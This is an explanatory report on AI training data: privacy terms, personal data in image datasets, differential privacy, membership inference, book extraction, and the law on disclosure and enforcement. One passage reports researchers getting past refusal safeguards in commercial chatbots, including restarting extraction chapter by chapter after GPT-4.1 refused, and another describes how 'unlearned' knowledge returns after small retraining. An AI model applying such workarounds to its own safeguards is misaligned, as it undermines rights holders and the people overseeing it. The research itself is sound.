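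At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This power depends largely on what a company has told its customers. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, let people believe it used face recognition only if they turned it on. It also kept photographs after users had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the photographs and the models it had trained on them. In 2024 the agency warned that quietly changing terms of service to allow AI training could also be unfair or deceptive.

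Children have stronger protection than adults. When the FTC updated its rules on online services for children under 13 in 2025, it explained that a service needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to another company for AI training. For adults' data, a company that clearly discloses training in its terms and keeps its promises faces much less risk of FTC action.

### Terms for users' chats

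Conversations with chatbots can be more revealing than public posts, because people ask about symptoms, debts and divorces. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. The study covers what the policies permit, which may be more than the companies actually do.

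Anthropic switched to an opt-out setting for training relatively late, in 2025, and extended how long it could keep the chats of people who allowed training from 30 days to five years. Existing users had to choose whether to allow training, but the setting was on by default. Business customers usually get better terms. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, while users of the ordinary ChatGPT have to turn training off.

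The difference between business and consumer terms probably reflects bargaining power. A bank will not buy a chatbot that might be trained on its clients' files, so it can insist on a contract that forbids training. An individual who objects can only look for a setting that turns training off.

### What an image dataset contained

In 2023, an academic project called DataComp released CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models. The images came from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) checked how much personal information the dataset contained.

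The researchers examined 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or about 12.8 million entries, and found thousands of images of credit cards and identity documents, including passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also found more than 800 CVs and cover letters that they matched to real people through LinkedIn and other searches. Some of the CVs gave details of disabilities, background checks or the applicants' children.

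The researchers estimated that the full dataset contains hundreds of millions of images with identifiable personal information. Faces account for much of that total. The dataset's makers had used software to find and blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed about 102 million. If the sample is typical, the full dataset also contains at least 800,000 CVs, and probably many more, because the team could not confirm every document it found.

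The audit shows that personal data can be "publicly available" even when the person did not intend it for general use. Someone who put her CV on a personal website in 2015 wanted an employer to read it, and someone whose passport scan appeared on a badly configured site may not have wanted anyone to see it. Many state laws would nonetheless treat at least the CV as public. The audit does not show that models trained on CommonPool can reproduce these documents.

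### Filtering and differential privacy

Developers can reduce the risk by removing personal information before training. Simple filters look for patterns, such as the @ sign in an email address or nine digits arranged like a US Social Security number. Other programs recognise names. This filtering takes little computation, and removing only contact details does little damage to a model. Removing every name would do far more damage, because the model would no longer learn who leads a country or who wrote a novel.

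Filters also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it to infer attributes such as the writer's location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. Removing identifiers can also shift the risk to someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found that when they deleted some people's details and retrained a model, it could reproduce other people's details that it had not revealed before.

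Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose a developer trains two models, one with a particular record in the training set and one without it. The method ensures that the two results are hard to tell apart. For any possible outcome, the following must hold whichever of the two models comes first:

probability for one model ≤ e^ε × probability for the other + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and a smaller value means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. In the usual method, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined changes of many examples. The noise hides the effect of any one example but preserves patterns that appear in thousands of them.

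In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is 2, so one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny additional allowance, δ. Someone who was initially 50 per cent sure that a record was in the training set could become at most about 88 per cent sure by studying the model. Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of passages from its training set and detected no memorisation.

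Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. It answered about 11 per cent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with about 40 per cent for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google described VaultGemma as roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the method prevents a model from learning facts that appear only once in the training set. The loss can also be greater for some groups than others. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy dropped most for groups with few examples, such as people with darker skin in a set of face photographs.

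VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 770 words), not a person. If five sequences mention the sister's illness, the guarantee for all five together has an ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and is almost no guarantee for her. A developer could protect each person instead, but it would first have to identify people throughout the training set to work out which passages concern the same person.

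A developer that uses differential privacy still collects and processes the data, so in Europe it needs a legal ground for training. The method makes it easier to argue that the finished model is anonymous and that the balance of interests favours the developer. Brown, Lee and colleagues, in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), argue that neither filtering nor differential privacy can match people's expectations about who should learn what. They recommend training only on text that people wrote explicitly for public use. That rule would allow a developer to train on the novelist's chapter, including its account of her sister's illness, because the novelist published it for anyone to read.

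## How can an outsider find out what a model was trained on?

A novelist who wants to enforce any rule on permission must first show that a developer used her book, and usually only the developer knows. She can test the model, read the training data summary the developer has to publish, or sue and demand its records. Tests work mainly for famous books, the summaries are vague, and lawsuits are expensive. Lawmakers in France and the European Parliament therefore want courts to presume that a work was used unless the developer proves otherwise.

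Some simple checks help a little. *The Atlantic* has published search tools for Books3 and Library Genesis that show an author whether they contain a pirated copy of her book, but not which developers trained on it. A website owner can look for a developer's crawler in her server logs, but even if she finds nothing, the developer may have got her pages from Common Crawl. Asking the chatbot doesn't help, because it has no record of its training set and may make up an answer.

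### Testing the model's confidence

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training set. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it learns from, so the model should be slightly more confident about a passage it has trained on than about a similar passage that is new to it. For a passage of n tokens, the simplest score is the average log-probability:

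score = (1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

A high predictability score is weak evidence by itself that a model trained on a passage, because any model can easily predict a cliché. The tester also needs to estimate how well the model would predict the passage if it had never trained on it. The most rigorous method is to train many reference models, some with the passage and some without, and see which group's scores are closer to the target model's. Methods that need less computation compare the target model's score with that of another company's model, or look only at the least predictable words in the passage.

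In 2023 Shi and colleagues tested a method for detecting training data. They used Wikipedia pages about events before and after the models' training, and the method separated the two groups much better than chance. But the groups also differed in date, so anyone could sort many of the pages by looking for recent names and years, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple classifiers that did this, without using a model's output, beat the published tests on the same data. When Duan and colleagues took both groups from the same source, most tests barely did better than guessing.

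The best evidence from 2025 comes from Hayes and colleagues, who trained reference models with up to a billion weights on ordinary web text. They measured how often their test scored a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unused one. In realistic conditions it did so less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of its results for individual texts were no more stable than a coin toss, because they changed with the random choices made in training. An outsider could hardly repeat this test on a leading chatbot, because it would require training many models of similar size. Researchers can check such methods properly only on models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, which *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examines.

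Even a test that rarely gives false alarms can produce many false accusations. Suppose a developer used 1,000 of 10,000 works, and a test catches 20 per cent of the used works while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It will produce 200 true accusations and 90 false ones, so almost a third of the accusations are wrong. It will also miss 800 of the used works. If the developer used only 100 of the 10,000 works, the same test will produce 20 true accusations and 99 false ones.

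An outsider doesn't know how many works the developer used. She also can't easily measure a test's false alarm rate, because she would need texts that are just like hers but were definitely not in the training set. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference therefore cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. That seems right for a single book. Large collections are more promising because weak signals from many documents add up. Puerto and colleagues found that tests that fail on a paragraph can succeed on a collection, so a newspaper with thousands of articles has a better chance of showing that its work was used than a poet does.

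A writer can also prepare a test in advance by generating 1,000 random strings of characters, picking one at random and hiding it on her web page. If a model was not trained on that page, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will assign the hidden string a higher probability than all the other 999. However, Meeus and colleagues (2024) could detect planted text in a small model only when the sequences were long and appeared 1,000 times, and even then imperfectly. A developer that removes duplicates will delete most of those copies. The method also cannot be used for books already in circulation.

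### Getting the text back out

Memorisation is much stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several hundred words of a novel almost exactly, coincidence is not a realistic explanation, and the tester doesn't need a statistical baseline.

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They then worked out how much of the book the model would reproduce this way at least half the time. This standard is demanding because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average.

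Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met this standard for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 per cent for the original Llama 65B. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13 per cent. The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most books, but that some books were memorised about ten times more heavily than the researchers' worst-case estimates. They could reconstruct a heavily memorised book from its opening words alone.

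Commercial chatbots have safeguards against repeating protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. The table shows the length in words of the longest passage they recovered from each of four books.

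| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | None |
| *Frankenstein* (out of copyright) | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The results are not directly comparable across models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Still, an outsider can sometimes get conclusive evidence cheaply. Recovering the Harry Potter text cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini.

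A book may have been in the training set even if outsiders can't extract it from the model. Meta trained Llama on books by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, yet Llama reproduced almost none of their text. A model can learn from a text without memorizing its wording, and safeguards can keep it from reproducing wording it has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the text by restarting the extraction at each chapter.

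They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing, as expected. They also recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3. An outsider cannot tell from these results whether any of the four developers trained on the romance.

Extraction therefore works best for famous books, which appear many times online. It is least likely to work for the unknown romance writers whom Judge Chhabria thought most exposed to competition from AI. Extraction also does not show where the developer got the text. A model may have learned a well-known passage from reviews and fan sites, and even a whole novel could have come from a pirated copy on an ordinary web page. Showing that the model repeated the words was enough for GEMA's claim against OpenAI over song lyrics, but an author who alleges that a developer downloaded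 books from a shadow library also needs evidence of the source.

### What developers must publish

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. It will not check individual works in a training set.

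The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum that developers must disclose. They must name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text, but they need not list individual works. Large companies must list the top 10 per cent of domains, so even a properly completed form would probably omit a novelist's small website. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* notes that developers can give less detail about licensed data.

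Many developers have not provided even this much. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl's index is public, so a website owner who knew the version could check whether it included her pages. Some developers said only that they "may use" a certain filter, and several summaries were hard to find.

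AIAL has since found many more summaries, and its grades for them vary widely. Pleias, a small French developer that trains on open data, gets A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, and Midjourney gets D and D+. Pleias's grades show that a developer can complete the form well, although this is easier for one that chose its data with disclosure in mind. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the Commission to develop best practices for the form.

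Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must say who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. A developer can disclose that its data includes copyrighted works without naming any of them. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets, but a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

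In 2024, then-Representative Adam Schiff proposed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. It would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in a training set at least 30 days before releasing a model. This stricter disclosure would help authors more than California's law, but developers often don't know who owns the text on a web page, and cleaning the data may have removed the author's name.

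People in Europe can also ask a company what personal data it holds about them. The novelist's sister could ask a developer this, but the GDPR limits the right when a company can show that it cannot identify the person in its data. She might then have to supply more information about herself, or point to the page that describes her illness, before the developer could search for it.

### What lawsuits have uncovered

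In an American lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs have used it to learn things that no outside test could have shown. The authors in *Bartz* learned the details of Anthropic's seven million pirated files and its later purchases of print books. In *Kadrey*, the authors' lawyers obtained records showing that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes of data from shadow libraries through the site Anna's Archive. They also obtained a message in which an engineer wrote that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right".

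Evidence from one lawsuit can help other copyright owners. The music publishers suing Anthropic learned from *Bartz* that the company had used pirate sites, and then brought their second lawsuit. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, cites the American evidence about Anthropic as an example of training on pirated books, which may not meet the lawful-access condition of the EU's mining exception.

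Discovery depends on what the developer has kept. OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted two early book datasets, and the authors suing it have had to fight for internal messages about why. Even surviving data can be hard to search. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided by November 2024, when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their work.

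Discovery can also intrude on the privacy of people who are not parties to the case. The newspapers asked for 20 million user conversations to show what ChatGPT produces in ordinary use, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed.

An individual author's largest obstacle is that she must file and pay for a plausible lawsuit before she sees any records. The TRAIN Act, a bill senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would provide a cheaper route. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, an order to produce the relevant records, without suing first. If the developer refused, courts would presume it had copied the work.

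### Presuming that the developer used the work

French courts offer less discovery than American courts, which makes a legal presumption that AI providers used cultural content more attractive in France. Senator Laure Darcos proposed one in December 2025, after talks between rights holders and AI companies that the French Senate's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* describes as unsuccessful. The Senate adopted the bill unanimously in April 2026.

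The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would require courts in civil cases to presume that a developer used a claimant's work if some indication makes that use plausible, unless the developer proves otherwise. The indication can concern how the developer built or runs the system, or what the system produces. If a chatbot repeated a page of a novel, for example, the novelist would not have to find the book in the training set. The rule would also apply to cases already in progress.

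Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) notes that the presumption changes the rules of evidence but creates no new right. A developer could still argue that the EU's text and data mining exception allowed it to copy the work. A photographer who had never reserved her rights might therefore benefit from the presumption and still lose her case.

Maurel argues that secrecy prevents creators from showing what companies have taken, and that the presumption would encourage licensing, which is almost non-existent in France outside the press. *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, was generally favourable.

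Opponents' main objection is that a developer cannot prove a negative. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues this in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). The deputy Éric Bothorel does too in *Amendement N°AC4* (2026), which proposes deleting the bill's only article and draws on arguments from the national bar council. They exaggerate the difficulty for a developer that has kept its training set. Software can search trillions of tokens for an exact phrase in less than a second, so the developer could look for the novel and let a court-appointed expert check the result. Proving that the dataset is complete would be harder. A small company that fine-tuned someone else's model would be in a worse position, because it may never have had the original data.

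The vagueness of "indication" is a more serious problem. Rudoni warns that works in the same genre nearly always resemble each other, so authors could bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement. A court that accepted similarity of style would repeat the mistake of the early membership tests, which treated a difference in date as evidence of training. A narrower law could require a long matching passage, or a record showing that the developer's crawler collected the page. Rudoni also asks why a presumption is needed when a claimant can already request a court-appointed expert. The most likely answer is that a presumption gives the developer a reason to cooperate with the expert.

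Some of the other objections are weaker. Bothorel says the bill violates the presumption of innocence in criminal cases, but the Senate's text applies only to civil ones. His argument that it conflicts with harmonised EU copyright law is harder to dismiss, because companies could challenge the law on that ground. Industry groups warn that some models might become unavailable in France, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that the groups have not named any.

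The bill is not yet law. A National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November 2026 (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day, the Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) instead asks the Commission to propose a rule presuming that developers used a copyrighted work if they have not fully met their transparency duties. A developer that lost such a case would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. The resolution is not binding. Parliament adopted it in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*).

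This largely avoids the problem of proving a negative, since a developer could escape the presumption by disclosing its data. But the Parliament also wants that disclosure to itemise every copyrighted work. A developer that trained on billions of web pages could realistically list their addresses, but it could not identify every photograph, quotation and comment on them. If the law required a complete list of works, the presumption would apply to almost every developer. A searchable list of web addresses and book titles would be more practical, and it would let the novelist check for her chapter without hiring a lawyer.

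## Why is a ban on training without permission hard to enforce?

A government can forbid training without permission, but it has little power over a developer that keeps its offices, money and customers elsewhere. It also has few good remedies once a developer has trained a model. A novelist who proves that a developer used her book may still find that other companies have copied the dataset and nobody can reliably remove the book's influence from the model. Supporters of a ban reply that few companies train the most capable models, and the threat of lawsuits would push those companies to buy licences.

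### What a ban could cover

People use the word "ban" for a general opt-in rule, for a law against one practice and for an order to a single company.

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a general opt-in rule. People could sue anyone who used their data without "express, prior consent", including to train a commercial generative model. The bill covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a person, and any copyrighted work a person has created. A developer could not get consent through its terms of service. A successful claimant would receive the greatest of her actual losses, three times the developer's profits from her data, and $1,000, and could also seek punitive damages.

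To train on the page from the novelist's memoir, a developer would need consent from the novelist, the sister and the friend who took the photograph. The bill has no exception for public facts, so the developer would apparently also need a senator's consent to train on an encyclopedia article about her. National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concludes that the bill would make the fair use defence meaningless. AGORA's database entry, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), still listed the bill as a proposal in January 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

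The EU has banned some specific practices. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The ban does not cover scraping faces to train an image generator that does not identify anyone, according to the European Commission's guidelines. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect in December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms.

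These practices are easier to police than training in general because the violation is visible in the product. Anyone who tries a face search engine can see that it holds strangers' faces, but a chatbot's users can't tell whether it was trained on an unlicensed novel.

Regulators can also use existing privacy law to order an individual company to stop. They have done this to Clearview AI, OpenAI and Meta, with very different results.

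### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview scraped more than 60 billion photographs from the internet for its face search service. Several European regulators found this illegal, fined the company and ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No |
| Britain | May 2022 | More than £7.5 million | Under appeal |
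| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France, for not complying | May 2023 | €5.2 million | No |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | No |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom, found that the company had paid nothing. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, reported in June 2026 that this was still true.

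Clearview has no known offices or assets in the EU for regulators to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect European fines. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the penalty notice, nobody from the company came to receive it. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply because it has no customers there. Its former chief executive said the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show whether someone is a French citizen.

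Regulators have looked for indirect methods of enforcement. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put Clearview's managers at risk if they travel to Europe.

Clearview did contest the British fine. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the case reached the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). One question is whether the company monitors people's behaviour, which would bring it under British law. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial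 recognition as monitoring*).

Clearview could not ignore the courts in the United States. In June 2024 it settled American privacy claims in a deal that lawyers valued at more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The company had scraped Americans and Europeans in the same way, so the outcomes differed more because of jurisdiction than because of how clear the violation was.

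Clearview is an extreme case, since OpenAI, Google and Meta have European offices and want European customers. But collecting fines from companies like these is also slow. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of them, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains that a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay.

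### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's privacy regulator temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the regulator agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met conditions that included a public information campaign, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. Within weeks the order had produced better notices and a way to object, but OpenAI's models kept whatever they had already learned from Italians' data.

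The regulator continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. One reason was that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training on personal data before it started, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one country deals chiefly with that country's regulator. In February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment. Italy's regulator argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before then. But the court held that the Italian regulator should have handed the case to Ireland, because it had not reached a final decision by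 then.

This was the first of OpenAI's ten objections, and it was enough to overturn the fine, so the judgment doesn't show whether the training was lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up European enforcement against generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors". PPC Land argues that the system gives companies an incentive to choose where in the EU to set up. That worry seems justified, because a company can change regulators mid-case by setting up or moving its main EU establishment before the final decision.

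### Brazil's order to Meta

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the regulator's reasons. People had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, and could not have expected this use. Meta had emailed its European users about the change but not its Brazilian ones, who needed eight steps to reach the objection form.

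Meta called the order a "step backwards for innovation" and asked the regulator to reconsider. The regulator refused on 10 July. On 30 August it lifted the suspension, except for the data of people under 18. In return, Meta promised to notify users at least 30 days in advance, make objecting easier and replace some identifying details.

The fine for disobeying Brazil's order to suspend AI data training would have been R$50,000 a day, or about US$9,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*. Meta's revenue in 2024 averaged about $450 million a day, which is more than the daily fine every two seconds. Meta probably complied because it has 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil and expects to do business there for years.

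The Brazilian case is good evidence that a regulator can quickly stop a large company if the training has not happened yet. It is much weaker evidence for an opt-in rule, because the regulator ended up accepting an opt-out for adults. Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before the order, and what would happen to that data. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta was already doing this kind of training in the United States.

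### Moving the training abroad

A developer can respond to a national ban by copying and training in another country. This problem ended Getty's British legal claim over AI training.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, warns that strict rules will drive AI companies out of Europe. It estimates that the EU's opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of extra economic output by 2035 compared with an opt-in rule, while unrestricted data mining would bring €1.2 trillion. The brief counts the remaining €258 billion as the cost of the opt-out. These figures imply that an opt-in rule would yield none of the €1.2 trillion, as if developers would license nothing useful and Europeans would gain nothing from models trained elsewhere. This assumption is very strong, so the estimate is weak evidence of what an opt-in rule would cost.

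A company can avoid a national ban by training its models abroad. But a company that moves its servers to Virginia still wants to sell to customers in Paris, so a government can make lawful training a condition of sale, wherever the training happened. The EU's AI Act does something similar by requiring model providers to have a copyright policy. This approach works best for a large market. A small country that set a much stricter condition might lose the product, and Meta withdrew some AI tools from Brazil during a dispute over training on personal data. A condition of sale also does little about free models, which anyone can download from a foreign website.

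### Owners nobody can find

Copyright lasts for decades after an author's death and needs no registration, so many works have owners whom nobody can identify or contact. Lawyers call these orphan works. The web has made the problem much larger, because almost every forum post and holiday photograph is under copyright too.

If a clerk needed five minutes to identify and contact the owner of each page in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive, the job would take about 180 million hours, or 100,000 working years. Many pages share an owner, and AI agents could now do much of the searching, but they can't get an answer from owners who have died or forgotten about an old blog.

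Google tried to solve this problem for books through a private agreement. Authors and publishers had sued it for scanning library books without permission, and in 2008 the parties announced a $125 million settlement. The settlement would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. A new registry would have looked for missing owners and paid them their share.

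Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He thought it would reward Google for copying without permission and give it a near-monopoly over unclaimed books, since no competitor could get the same rights. He also thought that Congress, not a private agreement, should decide who may use orphan works, whose owners can't be found. He suggested that many of the objections would disappear if the deal covered only owners who opted in, but an opt-in deal would have left out orphan works. Courts later ruled that Google's scanning of books for its search engine was fair use, and Congress has still not passed a law on orphan works.

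The Google Books case suggests that AI companies and authors' groups cannot license missing owners' works unless legislators authorise it. Biga calls the wider problem an "anticommons", in which so many people can veto a use that nobody benefits.

An opt-in rule that relied on private lawsuits would be hard to enforce for works whose owners can't be found, because missing owners don't sue. A supporter of the rule can coherently argue that developers should leave these works out, despite some loss of quality. But a developer could expect trouble from a large publisher and almost none from the owners of a million abandoned blogs, so it would have little reason to leave the blogs out.

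### Copies, synthetic data and distillation

Even a perfectly enforced ban would come after people had copied much of the material. Hosts took down the pirated Books3 collection in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, but the takedown did not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Models are also hard to withdraw once people have downloaded them. Meta counted more than a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. A court can order Meta to stop distributing Llama, but an author would have to find and sue the people who hold the other copies to have them removed.

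Training material can also influence a model that was not trained on it directly. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released small models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model. An author whose book helped to train Llama would have to trace the book's influence through both Meta and DeepSeek.

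Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, warn that developers could deliberately hide their use of copyrighted work by training on another model's output. A company could train a first model on novels, have it write millions of stories, delete any that repeated the originals and train a second model on the rest. The second training set would contain no copy of any novel, so an author would struggle to show copying or a close resemblance.

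Mukherjee and Chang propose that if a court finds the first model's training unlawful, courts should presume that models derived mainly from it are tainted. A later developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its data had an independent, lawful source or that it had verifiably unlearned the material. This puts the burden of proof on the company that has the records. But the presumption would not help an author until she had won a case against the first developer. It also risks protecting too much, because much of what a model learns from another is grammar, facts and style, which copyright does not protect.

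### Taking a work back out

Deleting a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. This limits remedies such as the Anthropic settlement's requirement that the company destroy its pirated files.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that later fixes cannot make unlawful training lawful. Even if a developer could make its model behave exactly as if it had never used a book, the copying would still have happened, much as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. The argument is sound where the training was illegal, but they assume that it was, and the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* held that the training before them was fair use.

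The reliable way to remove a work is to train the model again without it, which *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls "exact" unlearning. Retraining is expensive. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. At the same hourly price, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. No developer could repeat such a run each time someone objected. But developers regularly train new models, so it would cost less if a court ordered a company to leave a book out of the next one.

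Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the effects of unwanted text from an existing model. A simple method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the text less probable, and adds other training meant to preserve the model's remaining abilities. Afterwards the model's answers may show no trace of the text, but recent tests suggest that the model often still contains the information.

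*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists many ways to restore knowledge that a model was made to forget, including briefly training the model on harmless data. One team found that a single further training step could be enough. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues only stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, and the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the models retained rose from 21 to 83 per cent on average.

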